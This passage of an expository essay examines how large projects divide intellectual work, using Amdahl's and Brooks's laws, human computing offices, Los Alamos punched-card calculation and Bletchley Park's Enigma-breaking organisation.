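# What Large Collaborative Projects Show About Dividing Intellectual Work

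## What it means to divide intellectual work

Dividing intellectual work means splitting a problem, such as designing an operating system, breaking a cipher or proving a theorem, into parts that different people can work on, then combining their results. Governments, companies and volunteers have done this on very different scales. An office of human computers, who did long calculations by hand before electronic machines took over, might employ a few dozen people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than a hundred thousand. Such projects got far more done than any individual could have, but it is less clear how much of the hard thinking they divided and how much a few people did while the rest worked out the consequences.

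How to divide intellectual work has become a practical question for artificial intelligence. An AI system is software, so its operator can run as many copies as the hardware allows and set them all to work on one problem. Whether a thousand copies get much further than one depends partly on how far difficult work can be divided among them.

Suppose a publisher wants a long novel translated quickly and gives one chapter to each of thirty translators. Dividing a task into pieces for different people is called *decomposition*. If a character's nickname is a pun in chapter 2, the translator of chapter 20 has to translate it the same way. The *interface* is what the person working on one piece must know about the others, which here might be a shared list of names and recurring phrases. Work is *modular* when people can do each piece knowing little about the others, so a book of unconnected short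 stories would suit the publisher's plan better than a novel full of running jokes. At the end, somebody has to read the whole translation and make the voice consistent. That reading is a *serial step* because it cannot start until every chapter is finished, even if most of the translators are already free.

The same job can also split well or badly depending on where it is divided. If the publisher had given all the dialogue to one translator and all the description to another, the two would have had to consult on nearly every page. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared a conventional and an unconventional way of dividing one software design problem, and argued that the success of a division depends on the criteria used to make it.

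### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal work

Interdependence is how much progress on one piece of work changes what people have to do on another. The sociologist James Thompson sorted it into three kinds in his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*, and people who study organisations still start from his list.

In *pooled* interdependence, people work separately and somebody combines the results at the end, as when teachers each mark their own pile of exam scripts. In *sequential* interdependence, one person's output is the next person's input, as when an editor corrects a reporter's article. In *reciprocal* interdependence, each person's work affects the other's. If one friend books the flights for a holiday and another books the hotels, a cheaper flight a day later can change the hotel nights, and a full hotel can change the flight. Rice, Zackrison and Seibold mention in their encyclopedia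 entry *Coordination* that later researchers added a fourth kind, *team* interdependence, in which people work together at the same time, as in sport.

These kinds of work need different amounts of coordination, which matters when deciding how to divide them. *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020), a review of several hundred articles and books, explains that pooled work needs only rules and procedures, whereas reciprocal work needs feedback or mutual adjustment. A marking scheme is therefore enough for the teachers, but the friends have to keep phoning each other. Thompson expected organisations to arrange jobs according to these needs. In his order, reprinted in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), they first put reciprocally interdependent jobs together in a small local group with some autonomy,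 then place sequential jobs next to each other, and only after that group similar jobs together. This way, the discussions that take the most time and effort happen among a few people.

Thompson's scale ranks the three kinds of interdependence but does not measure them. Victor and Blackburn (1987) make this criticism in *Interdependence*. Following two earlier critics, they ask whether three pooled links amount to more or less interdependence than one reciprocal link, and Thompson gives no way to answer. A large project usually contains all three kinds, so calling it "pooled" or "reciprocal" is at best a rough summary.

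Interdependence depends only partly on the work itself, because managers can change it by dividing the work differently. Raveendran and colleagues describe a tool for this called the design structure matrix, which lists every subtask along both its rows and its columns and marks which depends on which. A designer can reorder the rows and columns until the marks form clusters, then give each cluster to one person or team. This works if the designer knows the subtasks in advance. When the work is new or keeps changing, Raveendran and colleagues argue, nobody can divide it finely until people have started doing it, and they discover the tasks as they go. Much research is presumably like this, since a mathematician who could list every step of a proof and the links between them would already have most of the proof.

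### Amdahl's law

Steps that must be done one after another limit what extra workers can achieve, and the standard way to calculate the limit comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the idea that the future lay in machines with many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production programs went on "housekeeping", the moving and organising of data, and that this part seemed to be sequential. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third of its size. Halving it would leave a fifth of the work sequential, and then no number of processors could make the whole more than five times faster. Cutting it to a third would leave a little over an eighth, which raises the limit to between seven and eight times. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

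His paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

where p is the share of the job that workers can split, n is the number of workers and S(n) is how many times faster they finish than one worker would. To see where it comes from, let one worker take one unit of time over the whole job. The part that does not split still takes 1 − p, whoever is available. The rest took p and now takes p/n.

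Saylor Academy, which offers free online courses, gives the example of a 20-hour task of which 95% can be divided among workers, leaving one hour that cannot. Ten workers need that hour plus a tenth of the other 19, or 2.9 hours, so they finish 6.9 times faster than one worker. A hundred workers finish 16.8 times faster and a thousand finish 19.6 times faster, so the last nine hundred save about ten minutes. No number of workers can make the job more than 20 times faster, because the one hour remains. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves at nearly the same rate.

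Amdahl's formula applies to a job of fixed size, but people with more workers often take on a bigger job. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports on three physics and engineering programs run on 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial. Amdahl's formula predicts a speedup of about 110 to 200 for those fractions, but Gustafson's group measured 1,016 to 1,021. The group had made the problems bigger to suit the machine, using finer grids or more time steps, while the serial work of loading the program and handling input and output stayed about the same. Gustafson suggested that it is more realistic to hold the running time constant and ask how much work fits into it. Measured that way, if 5% of the running time on a thousand processors is serial, the machine does about 950 times as much work as one processor could in the same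 time.

Gustafson called the older argument a misuse of Amdahl's formula, but his results don't change its arithmetic, because a job of fixed size still has a maximum speedup. Amdahl's calculation is about *latency*, how long one job takes from start to finish. Gustafson's is closer to *throughput*, how many jobs are finished in a given time. A publisher with a thousand translators cannot get one novel translated much sooner than a publisher with a hundred, but it can publish many more novels. When a project has a single goal, such as proving one theorem or building one weapon, people usually care about latency, and solving a bigger problem is no substitute for solving the one they have.

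Amdahl's formula also leaves out any overhead from splitting the divisible part of a task. Amdahl expected overhead even between processors, which interfere with each other less than people do. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory would require 2.2 times the hardware of one but, because of this interference, deliver only about 1.8 times the performance.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, a project that employed over a thousand people at its peak and took perhaps 5,000 man-years between 1963 and 1966. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book of essays on that experience, he attacks measuring a job in man-months, as though twelve people working for one month were the same as one person working for twelve. He writes that this is true of reaping wheat, because reapers don't need to talk to each other, but that bearing a child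 takes nine months no matter how many women take part. Programming a large system falls between these extremes, and Brooks gives two reasons why it is harder to divide than reaping.

One is training. Every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so this cost rises in proportion to the number of workers. The other is communication, and it rises faster. If every worker has to coordinate with every other, n workers have

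n(n − 1)/2

pairs to keep in touch. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred people make 4,950, so a project that grows tenfold has 110 times as many lines of communication. At some size the talking eats up everything that the division of labour saved.

Brooks's law follows from this: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks says he is "oversimplifying outrageously", but he illustrates the law with an example that uses invented numbers. Three programmers have four months to do twelve man-months of work, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. Nine man-months of work remain and two months are left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so the team does two man-months of work that month instead of the planned five. Seven man-months of work then remain for five people to do in one month. Someone must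 also redivide the job from three parts into five, which throws away some finished work and lengthens the testing. The product arrives as late as if the manager had hired nobody. This result depends on the project already being late. If the two people had joined at the start, they would have had time to make up for the work lost to training. Researchers have since tested the law on real projects.

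The count of pairs is also a worst case, since it assumes that everybody needs to talk to everybody. Brooks describes Harlan Mills's proposal for avoiding this, in which one chief programmer designs and writes each segment of the system and a team of specialists supports him, as an operating team supports a surgeon. Two hundred people form 19,900 possible pairs, but if they work in twenty teams of ten, Brooks says that only twenty minds need to be coordinated, which makes 190 pairs. The formula therefore shows the communication burden of dividing work badly more than a fixed burden of size. Brooks could cite only one small-scale trial of Mills's idea, though he reports that it went very well.

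Both formulas, Amdahl's and the count of pairs, treat workers as identical, but Brooks cites a study of experienced programmers in which the best were about ten times as productive as the worst. He also argues that hiring only the best would not be enough. Ten people on OS/360, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, would still need ten years, even if communicating less in a small team made them another seven times as productive. By then the system might be obsolete.

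Both formulas also start from a job whose contents are already known. Neither accounts for a worker who notices that half of the job is unnecessary, or who finds a method that makes an impossible job possible. Adding people may make such discoveries more likely, which would be a reason to add them apart from sharing out the labour.

### Founding idea, architect, integrator

Large intellectual projects involve three different jobs. People who doubt that hard work can be divided often treat them as one when they say that a few great minds did what mattered and the others filled in. For a dictionary that traces the history of every word, someone first thinks of using dated quotations to show how a word's meaning changed. This is the *founding idea*, the insight that makes a project possible or changes its course. The *architect* then decides how to divide the work, in this case by having volunteers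 each read certain books and copy out sentences on standard slips. The *integrator* joins the pieces and sees when they do not fit, which here means sorting the slips, noticing that two readers have mistaken different words for the same one, and writing the entry.

One person may do all three jobs, but each limits a project differently. A project may need a founding idea only once, and anyone could come up with it, so a larger group might find it sooner. The architect's work comes early, and much of the other work has to wait for it. The integrator's load grows with the number of pieces, so integration is the most likely of the three to become a bottleneck as a project keeps adding people.

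Brooks, who has most to say about architects, uses the word more narrowly, for whoever specifies what the user of a system will see. The people who build the system decide many of its internal boundaries. Brooks argues that a system is easy to use only if its design follows one set of ideas, and that such a design has to come from one mind or a very few that agree. He writes that fresh concepts often come from implementers or users, but the architect has the authority to leave out a good idea that does not fit with the rest.

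Brooks's rule of thumb for scheduling a software project suggests how much time joining the pieces can take. He gives a third of the schedule to planning, only a sixth to writing the code, and half to testing, first of the components and then of the whole system. Writing the code is the part a manager can most easily divide among many programmers. Brooks found that few projects planned for this much testing, but most ended up doing it anyway.

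Brooks also recalls bypassing his own architects on OS/360. The architecture manager said that a team of ten could write the specifications properly in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The control program manager said that 150 people, who would otherwise be waiting, could do it on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, so a group fifteen times as large took as long as the architects had said they would need. Brooks judged the result to be much worse, and estimated that its lack of unity added a year to the debugging. This is one manager's recollection, and nobody can know whether the ten would have kept to their estimate.

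The episode suggests questions about any large intellectual project. How did its leaders divide the work, and what did each worker have to know about the other pieces? How did anyone check a piece before relying on it? Who joined the pieces together, and what happened when that person was absent or, as at IBM, when somebody decided to do without them?

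## Teams of human computers

Astronomers, surveyors and armies turned to human computers because they needed more arithmetic than one person could do, and they had to find ways to divide the work and catch mistakes. *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* (Grier, 2001) begins the history of such teams with three people who calculated a comet's orbit.

### Halley's comet

Edmond Halley knew that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would change the date of his comet's return, but he never found a simple formula for the effect. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut devised a model of the orbit that he could solve only numerically. In the summer of 1758 he recruited two friends, the astronomer Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, a clockmaker's wife. The three calculated for nearly five months in the Luxembourg Palace in Paris. In November Clairaut announced that the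 comet would pass closest to the sun on 13 April 1759, but it did so on 13 March.

The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert called Clairaut's calculation "more laborious than deep", and took the error as proof that calculation added nothing to the understanding of comets. This was harsh, because Clairaut had warned that the small quantities he left out might add up to about a month, and the nineteenth-century historian of science Whewell records that he had asked in advance for that much leeway. Clairaut predicted that this orbit would last some 618 days longer than the one before, so his error was about a twentieth of the change he was trying to predict. More helpers would have sped up the calculation but not corrected this kind of error, because they would have left out the same quantities.

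Clairaut could not easily have found many more helpers. *Unforgotten sisters*, a profile of Lepaute in the magazine Cosmos, points out that the work required knowledge of physics and mathematics and could not be done by mechanically following rules. Before a project could employ eighty people instead of three, somebody had to remove the need for that knowledge.

### De Prony's logarithms

Gaspard de Prony, a civil engineer, became head of the French land survey in 1791. The revolutionary government was introducing decimal units for everything, including angles, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. The government asked de Prony for new ones, on a scale meant to impress the world. He reckoned that he would not live to finish them using the old methods. In an 1824 speech, he recalled opening Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop at the passage on pin-making, where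 each worker does one small part of the job (*Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*). He decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

De Prony divided his staff into three sections. Four or five distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight people with experience of turning formulas into numbers then worked out the top line of each hundred-line sheet. Seventy or eighty others filled in the remaining 99 lines. Members of this last group only had to be able to add, subtract and write legibly. Most of them, according to Grier, had been servants to the aristocracy, which the Revolution had just overthrown.

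People who can only add and subtract can fill in a table of logarithms by the *method of differences*. It is easiest to see with a table of squares:

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

The first difference is the gap between a square and the next one, and the second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next. The second difference is always 2, so anyone who has the top line can produce the rest. To get the second line, they add 1 and 3 to make 4, then 3 and 2 to make 5. For the third line, they add 4 and 5 to make 9, then 5 and 2 to make 7. They never multiply, and they don't need to know that the second column contains squares.

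This works because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which goes up by 2 whenever n goes up by 1. Cubes need a third column of differences. In general, a polynomial whose highest power is k needs k columns, because each round of subtraction lowers the highest power by one. Over a short range, a polynomial can approximate a logarithm very closely. The mathematicians had to find that polynomial, determine the range over which it was accurate enough, and decide how many decimals to carry.

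They had to be careful, because errors in the top line grow. If the second difference in the table above is slightly wrong, the error in the square after 99 more lines is 99 × 98 / 2 = 4,851 times as large. The person doing the additions wouldn't notice, because each addition would still be correct.

De Prony divided the work so that the additions on each sheet had to be done in order, but nobody working on one sheet needed to know what was on another. Each worker needed only a line of numbers and a rule for adding them. He says that each person in the third section did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day and that the workshop calculated everything twice. It produced about 2.3 million numbers, of which at most 1% came directly from formulas. He noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence". When a minister later asked for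 a shorter, portable table, de Prony's staff calculated it from scratch, twice, in nine days. He judged that copying it from the big tables would have taken months and introduced mistakes.

De Prony was describing his own success some thirty years later, while the French and British governments were discussing whether to print the tables, and other evidence does not fully support his account. He says the work took less than two years. Roegel, who studied the manuscripts, dates it from 1793 to the middle of 1796 in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (2011). He also cites a 1795 report according to which de Prony had only 15 computers, producing 600 results a day. More importantly, Roegel found that the instructions left a great deal unspecified, which he thinks de Prony probably realised too late. Even in addition, two people who round at different points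 can get different last digits. The French astronomer Delambre tested the tables and praised their accuracy, but nobody ever published them in full as planned.

### The Mathematical Tables Project

In January 1938 the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency that created jobs for the unemployed, started the Mathematical Tables Project, a computing office in New York organized much like de Prony's. At its height the project had 450 human computers and 12 mathematicians, according to Grier's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*. That is about 37 computers per mathematician, compared with about six in de Prony's office.

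Established mathematicians did not want to run a relief project. Arnold Lowan, who taught mathematics and physics at two local colleges, agreed to lead it, and he found his chief mathematician, Gertrude Blanch, in his evening class. She had a doctorate from Cornell but was keeping the books for a hat business. Earlier she had spent 14 years in clerical jobs and risen to office manager. Rankin, in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*, suggests that Blanch learned how to divide up work in those jobs, and that skill may have been as useful to the project as her doctorate.

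Most of Blanch's staff knew very little arithmetic. According to NIST's *Prehistory*, an account by the US standards agency, which supported the project under its earlier name, most of them only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so Blanch had them write positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. The people who added followed a sign on the wall: two black numbers make a black number, and two red numbers make a red number. If they had one of each, they handed the sheet to a group that could subtract.

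Each of her worksheets broke a formula into single operations, with a space for every intermediate result, so that a worker could follow the calculation line by line and a colleague could check it. The office worked mostly with pencil and paper, even though desk calculators were common by then, because the agency wanted to employ as many people as possible.

De Prony had relied on doing everything twice. Blanch found this was not enough, because different people using the same method on the same numbers tend to make the same mistakes. She instead tested finished tables by running the method of differences backwards. Suppose someone has copied the squares as 1, 4, 9, 17, 25, 36, 49. The first differences are 3, 5, 8, 8, 11, 13 and the second differences are 2, 3, 0, 3, 2. The second differences should all be 2, and the irregular ones are centred on the 17, which shows that it is the error.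 The checker only subtracts and does not repeat the original calculation, so is unlikely to repeat its errors.

*The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, reports that users found few errors, if any, in the project's published volumes. It counts 28 volumes, published by Columbia University Press, while NIST counts 37. The two figures probably cover different sets of publications, since the National Bureau of Standards' *Mathematical Tables* (1947) lists the Columbia books as only one of several series.

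Blanch's planning committee did nearly all of the mathematics. In the 1930s methods of calculation were scattered across the literature of a dozen fields, from astronomy to electrical engineering, so she sent assistants to three New York libraries to look for them. The committee chose a method and turned it into worksheets. The project's leaders used its few adding machines to calculate the starting values and check the results. This planning was a serial step, so hiring another hundred people would have helped fill in the worksheets faster but would not have produced more of them.

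Even the planners had trouble finding time for their work. Ida Rhodes, a mathematician and former nurse who was Blanch's closest colleague, recalled that she spent much of the day looking after workers with tuberculosis, epilepsy and other conditions, so she and Blanch began their own work in the evening, when everyone else had gone home.

During the war the project did secret work, and Blanch became skilled at writing worksheets that didn't reveal the problem being solved. She left out the units, the physical description and the assumptions behind the analysis. The workers received very little information about the problem, which suited work in which each person only had to add correctly.

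### Card decks at Los Alamos

The physicists designing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, set up their own hand-computing group in 1943. It began with about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists, and grew to 25 people. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how they used electromechanical desk calculators and followed forms that their first supervisor, Mary Frankel, filled in. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) illustrates her method with the formula (a + b)/2. One row of the form showed where to find a, and the next showed where to find b. The computer added them in the third row and divided the sum by 2 in the fourth. Frankel also set the number of decimal places, and the group ran important calculations twice.

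By late 1943 the group could not keep up. The laboratory did not have enough housing to recruit more people, so it ordered IBM punched-card machines of the kind businesses used for their accounts. Each machine read numbers from holes in cards and could do only certain operations, such as multiplying, adding or sorting. Stanley Frankel, Eldred Nelson and Naomi Livesay wrote a program for the machines to simulate an implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. Livesay was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on the machines.

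The IBM machines were late, so in March 1944 the physicists tried the program out on the hand-computing group. Normally each person carried a calculation through from one step to the next. Now one person only added, another only multiplied, another only cubed, and each wrote the result on an index card and passed it along. Richard Feynman, who helped run the trial, remembered it as far faster than the old way. It matched the speed that he and his colleagues expected from the machines. When the machines arrived in April, he arranged a race between them and the hand-computing group. The two were almost tied for two days, but then the people began to tire, while the machines could run for three shifts a day.

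Engineers now call this arrangement *pipelining*. Suppose a calculation has four operations and each takes a minute. A card takes four minutes to pass through four people, but the first person can start a new card every minute, so 50 cards take 53 minutes. If the same four people had divided the cards among themselves and each done all four operations, they would have needed 50 minutes. Pipelining alone therefore saves no time. The trial was presumably so fast because nobody had to switch between operations. But a machine that can only multiply cannot do all the operations on its own share of the cards, so a pipeline is the only way to keep it in constant use.

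At first the IBM machines were often idle. A deck of cards represented the state of the imploding bomb at one instant, and about a dozen machine operations advanced it to the next. Each instant depended on the one before, so nobody could start a new round until the deck had finished the last one, and other machines had nothing to process while the multiplier ran.

The machine staff, most of them young soldiers with technical training, solved this by running two and sometimes three problems at once, using cards of a different colour for each so that the decks did not get mixed up. If each of the twelve operations took five minutes, a round would take an hour, and a problem that needed 200 rounds would take 200 hours. Three decks started 20 minutes apart would all be finished after 200 hours and 40 minutes. This would nearly triple throughput but leave latency unchanged, because each deck would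 still take 200 hours.

The staff had to take care to keep the decks apart. According to Seidel's *From Mars to Minerva*, they also had to rewire the machines' control panels, check every calculation, and redo perhaps a third of them. The mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to the laboratory, found the timing so frustrating that he later preferred electronic computers that did one thing at a time. The laboratory also still needed the hand-computing group, because the arithmetic became too complicated for the machines when the simulated shock wave reached the boundary between two materials. People with desk calculators then took over until the wave had crossed the boundary.

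### How much faster the work became

Historians and participants give very different figures for the improvement, partly because some are measuring latency and others throughput.

| Account | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Time to process one problem | 3 months | About 3 weeks |
| Feynman | Problems finished | 3 in nine months | 9 in three months |
| Archer | Problems finished | Fewer than 1 a month | 12 in four months |

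Lewis says the coloured cards played a significant part in reducing latency. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives a similar figure, a drop from three months to less than three weeks. Colour-coding could not have done this by itself, for the reason just given. The three-month starting point is also doubtful. It is for the first problem, when everyone was still learning, and Archer says that problem was finished in May 1944, less than two months after the machines arrived.

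The throughput figures are more reliable, although Feynman exaggerates the increase in *Los Alamos From Below*. He remembered three problems in the first nine months, but Lewis counts eight by the end of 1944, or nearly one a month. Archer counts twelve between April and July 1945, or three a month. Output therefore rose a little more than threefold, not the ninefold that Feynman's numbers imply. Running up to three problems at once could account for most of the increase.

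Feynman had to explain that his group's monthly output did not show how long each problem took. Shortly before the first bomb test, the physicist Robert Christy asked him to calculate the energy release of the final design within about a month. Feynman said it was impossible. Christy reasoned that since the group was finishing nearly two problems a month, one problem must take two or three weeks. Feynman replied that each problem took much longer, and that the group was working on several in parallel.

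To meet Christy's deadline the staff had to shorten a single job, which pipelining could not do. They put all other problems aside, worked extra hours and found a faster way to deal with mistakes. Until then, when someone discovered an error several rounds back, they had to return to that point and do everything again. The staff noticed that a wrong number affected only the cards near it in the next round, then a few more in the round after. They could therefore keep running the full deck of about 50 cards, errors included, while they recalculated just ten cards around the mistake. The small deck moved through the machines faster, caught up with the large one and replaced the bad cards, and the staff finished in time.

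### Telling the staff what it was for

Feynman himself attributed the faster work to the soldiers learning its purpose, and said that "all that had to be done was to tell them what it was". They had been punching numbers for months without knowing why. He got permission to tell them that they were helping to build a bomb, and he recalled a "complete transformation". By his account, they worked at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented programs of their own.

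The timing gives Feynman some support. Archer thinks the talk probably took place in April 1945, when the run of twelve began, after a month in which the group finished no problems. But Archer relies on Feynman's own recollections and infers the date from the output that the talk is supposed to explain. The laboratory had also begun using new multipliers in November 1944, some of which could divide, and this removed several manual steps from each round. In January 1945 Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who by Feynman's account had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anybody. Neither change affected output immediately, so they don't fully explain the jump in April, but staff may have needed time to get used to them. The coloured decks would have raised output regardless of the staff's mood, though the soldiers might never have thought of them if they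 had not cared about the result.

Nobody told the hand-computing group what its work was for, and Lewis gives no output figures for comparing it with the soldiers. Blanch's staff in New York also did secret calculations without knowing their purpose, and de Prony thought that his least educated workers were the most accurate. All of these people carried out procedures that somebody else had designed. The soldiers at Los Alamos were redesigning theirs, and to invent the ten-card correction they had to understand how one number on a card affected its neighbours. Knowing the purpose plausibly helped them do that, but Feynman's story is the only direct evidence that it did.

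## Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

The human computers followed procedures that somebody else had written. Codebreakers facing an unbroken cipher had to find a procedure first, and then they too needed a large staff to carry it out. Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, was the wartime headquarters of the Government Code and Cypher School, Britain's agency for reading foreign governments' secret messages. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) reports that it had about 200 staff in September 1939 and 8,955 in January 1945. *Historicising Knowledge-Intensive Organizations* (Grey and Sturdy, 2006) cites an estimate that only about a tenth of them did high-level work such as codebreaking, translation and intelligence assessment. The others operated machines, typed, filed, cooked and drove buses.

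### The Enigma machine

German forces enciphered most of their radio messages on Enigma, a portable machine that looked like a typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard and three wheels and lit up a different letter on a panel. At least one wheel turned with every keystroke, so pressing O four times might give Q, M, P and W. A receiving operator whose machine was set up the same way typed in those letters and got the original message back.

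An eavesdropper with a captured Enigma still needed the settings: which wheels were in the machine and in what order, where they started, and which pairs of letters the plugboard joined. In *Enigma*, Copeland puts the number of possible settings at more than a thousand million million. But all the operators on one network used the same basic settings for a day, so anyone who worked them out from one message could read everything else the network sent that day.

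The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski made the first breakthrough in 1932, when he worked out the wiring of the military Enigma's wheels without having seen the machine. He used intercepted messages, the mathematics of permutations and documents that a German informer had sold to the French. The British had largely given up on the military Enigma by the summer of 1939, when the Poles gave them a reconstructed machine and the results of the Polish work. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician who joined Bletchley that September, knew little about this history. He later wrote that he had not appreciated the debt to Rejewski until he read an article about it in 1981.

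### From radio signal to intelligence report

Suppose a German air force station in Italy sends a report in Morse code early one morning in 1944. An operator at an intercept station listens and writes down the letters. This takes great skill when the signal is faint, but the operator doesn't need to know German. Grey and Sturdy quote an operator who complained in a staff journal that "we are not kept sufficiently informed about the character of our work".

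The message then went by teleprinter or motorcycle to Hut 6, the section that attacked army and air force Enigma. Hut 6 received 3,000 to 4,000 messages a day, according to *Procedure Used in Machine Decoding*, an account by the 6812th Signal Security Detachment, an American unit that worked with it. Clerks in the Registration Room sorted the messages by network. They had to know how to recognise each network from a message's external features, but they didn't need to know its contents.

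Next, the codebreakers of the Watch look for a message whose wording they can guess. They need to know German, how each station phrases its routine reports, and what it has sent before. If they find one, they draw up instructions for a *bombe*, a machine that searches for the settings. The Machine Room sends these instructions to an outstation, where Wrens (members of the Women's Royal Naval Service) set up the bombe and write down each result. They can do this without knowing what the message is about.

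Once the Watch had the settings, a typist in the Decoding Room entered the message on a British cipher machine adapted to work like an Enigma. If German came out, the settings were right. Every other message the network sent that day could then go directly to the typists. Hut 6 therefore had to search for settings only once per network per day, but type out decodes thousands of times.

The decoded message goes to Hut 3. Staff there translate it, work out what it means in light of earlier messages and decide which commanders need it. They also disguise the information so that the Germans will not realise from its use that somebody is reading their messages. They need to know a great deal about the German forces but very little about Enigma's wheels and plugboards.

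Welchman designed this arrangement early in the war. Sale explains in *Gordon Welchman* that Welchman saw that one break would release a whole day's messages and that Bletchley would need an organisation ready to handle them. He proposed pairing each codebreaking hut with an intelligence hut: Hut 6 with Hut 3 for the army and air force, and Hut 8 with Hut 4 for the navy. Edward Travis, the deputy head, backed the plan, and it lasted for the rest of the war with few changes. Welchman divided codebreaking from intelligence at a point where little except German text had to pass between them, and he later thought this was probably his greatest contribution to the war.

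### Cribs, menus and the bombe

A *crib* is German text that a codebreaker thinks a message contains, such as a title or the opening of a daily weather report. Enigma's wiring prevented it from enciphering a letter as itself, so codebreakers could slide the crib along the message and reject any place where a letter in the crib lined up with the same letter in the message. A 20-letter crib passes this test at a random wrong place with probability (25/26)²⁰, or about 46%, so the test rules out more than half of the wrong places.

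The codebreaker then drew a *menu*, a diagram of the links between the letters of the crib and those of the message. Here is a short example using the German word for weather:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed German | W | E | T | T | E | R |
| Intercepted letters | K | R | E | P | L | T |

E is paired with R at place 2, R with T at place 6, and T with E at place 3, which forms a loop. A codebreaker using the loop first guesses which letter the plugboard joins to E, for instance A. For any position of the wheels, that guess determines which letter must be joined to R, then which must be joined to T, and finally which must be joined to E. If this last letter is not A, the guess is wrong for that position. If all 26 guesses about E are wrong, that position is ruled out.

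A wrong guess passes the test of a loop by chance about one time in 26. Three wheels in a given order have 26³ = 17,576 positions, and 26 guesses at each position make 456,976 combinations. One loop leaves about 17,576 wrong combinations, far too many for people to check, while four loops leave about one. The crib therefore has to contain several loops, which depends on both its length and luck.

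Alan Turing, another Cambridge mathematician, designed the bombe to run this test electrically. The Poles' earlier search machine relied on how German operators sent their starting positions, a procedure the Germans changed in May 1940. Turing's machine relied on cribs instead, so it still worked. Welchman then improved it by adding the *diagonal board*. A plugboard lead that joins E to A also joins A to E. Welchman's wiring applied this to every deduction the bombe made, so wrong guesses led to contradictions sooner and codebreakers could use cribs with fewer loops.

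The bombe had to repeat the test for every wheel order. Army and air force operators chose three wheels from a box of five, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 orders and just over a million wheel positions. A standard bombe tried three orders in one run of up to 20 minutes. One bombe would therefore need 20 runs, or up to 6 hours and 40 minutes, to try all 60 orders. Twenty bombes could finish within 20 minutes, and the bombe operators would not need to know each other's results.

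Codebreakers could also shorten the search by noticing German habits. According to operating instructions on Codes and Ciphers, a website about wartime Bletchley, the Germans avoided putting a wheel in the same slot two days in a row. If the codebreakers knew the previous day's wheel order, this left 32 possible orders, which a bombe could try in 11 runs instead of 20.

The search needed many people because each bombe took ten operators over a 24-hour day. By 1945 the agency had about 200 bombes in Britain, which Smith says required more than 2,000 staff. Its managers also learned to use the machines better. *The History of Hut 6*, an internal history, reports that the standard bombes completed 7,012 jobs in May 1943 and 20,887 in December 1944, although the number of machines only roughly doubled and the average job did not get smaller. It attributes the improvement largely to better communication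 between sections and to daily records that drew attention to delays.

Bombes could not find the crib, which was a codebreaker's guess at some of the words in a message. If the guess was wrong, using 20 bombes instead of one only shortened the failed search from nearly seven hours to 20 minutes. Clerks helped by keeping records of past messages. One punched-card section had about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians, and codebreakers used its indexes to find phrases that a station had sent before. Several people could also look for cribs on different networks at the same time. But for any one message, somebody had to recognise which words the station had probably used that day.

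Having more bombes let codebreakers try less certain cribs, though somebody still had to think of a plausible one. Arthur Lewis, an American who worked in Hut 6, wrote in the *American 6813 Division History* (1945) that for much of the war his section had to abandon many possible breaks because there was only enough bombe time for the most urgent networks. When American bombes became available, he wrote, the codebreakers could attack networks they had given up and take bigger risks on the others.

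### Naval Enigma and Banburismus

The German navy chose its three Enigma wheels from a set of eight, which gave 336 possible wheel orders (8 × 7 × 6). Testing them all required 112 runs of a bombe. In the summer of 1941 Bletchley still had only about six bombes, and even with all of them, Hut 8 could have needed more than six hours for one full search.

Hut 8 was also short of good cribs. In August 1940 Frank Birch, who ran the naval section, wrote to Travis that he was worried about Turing and his colleague Peter Twinn. Birch wanted them to try cribs that could fit in a huge number of ways. Testing these would have taken at least eight months even with enough bombes and staff, which Bletchley lacked. According to *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, on the Codes and Ciphers website, codebreakers had already spent months on the messages of a single day, 8 May 1940, when Foss took them over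 in August. He broke them in November.

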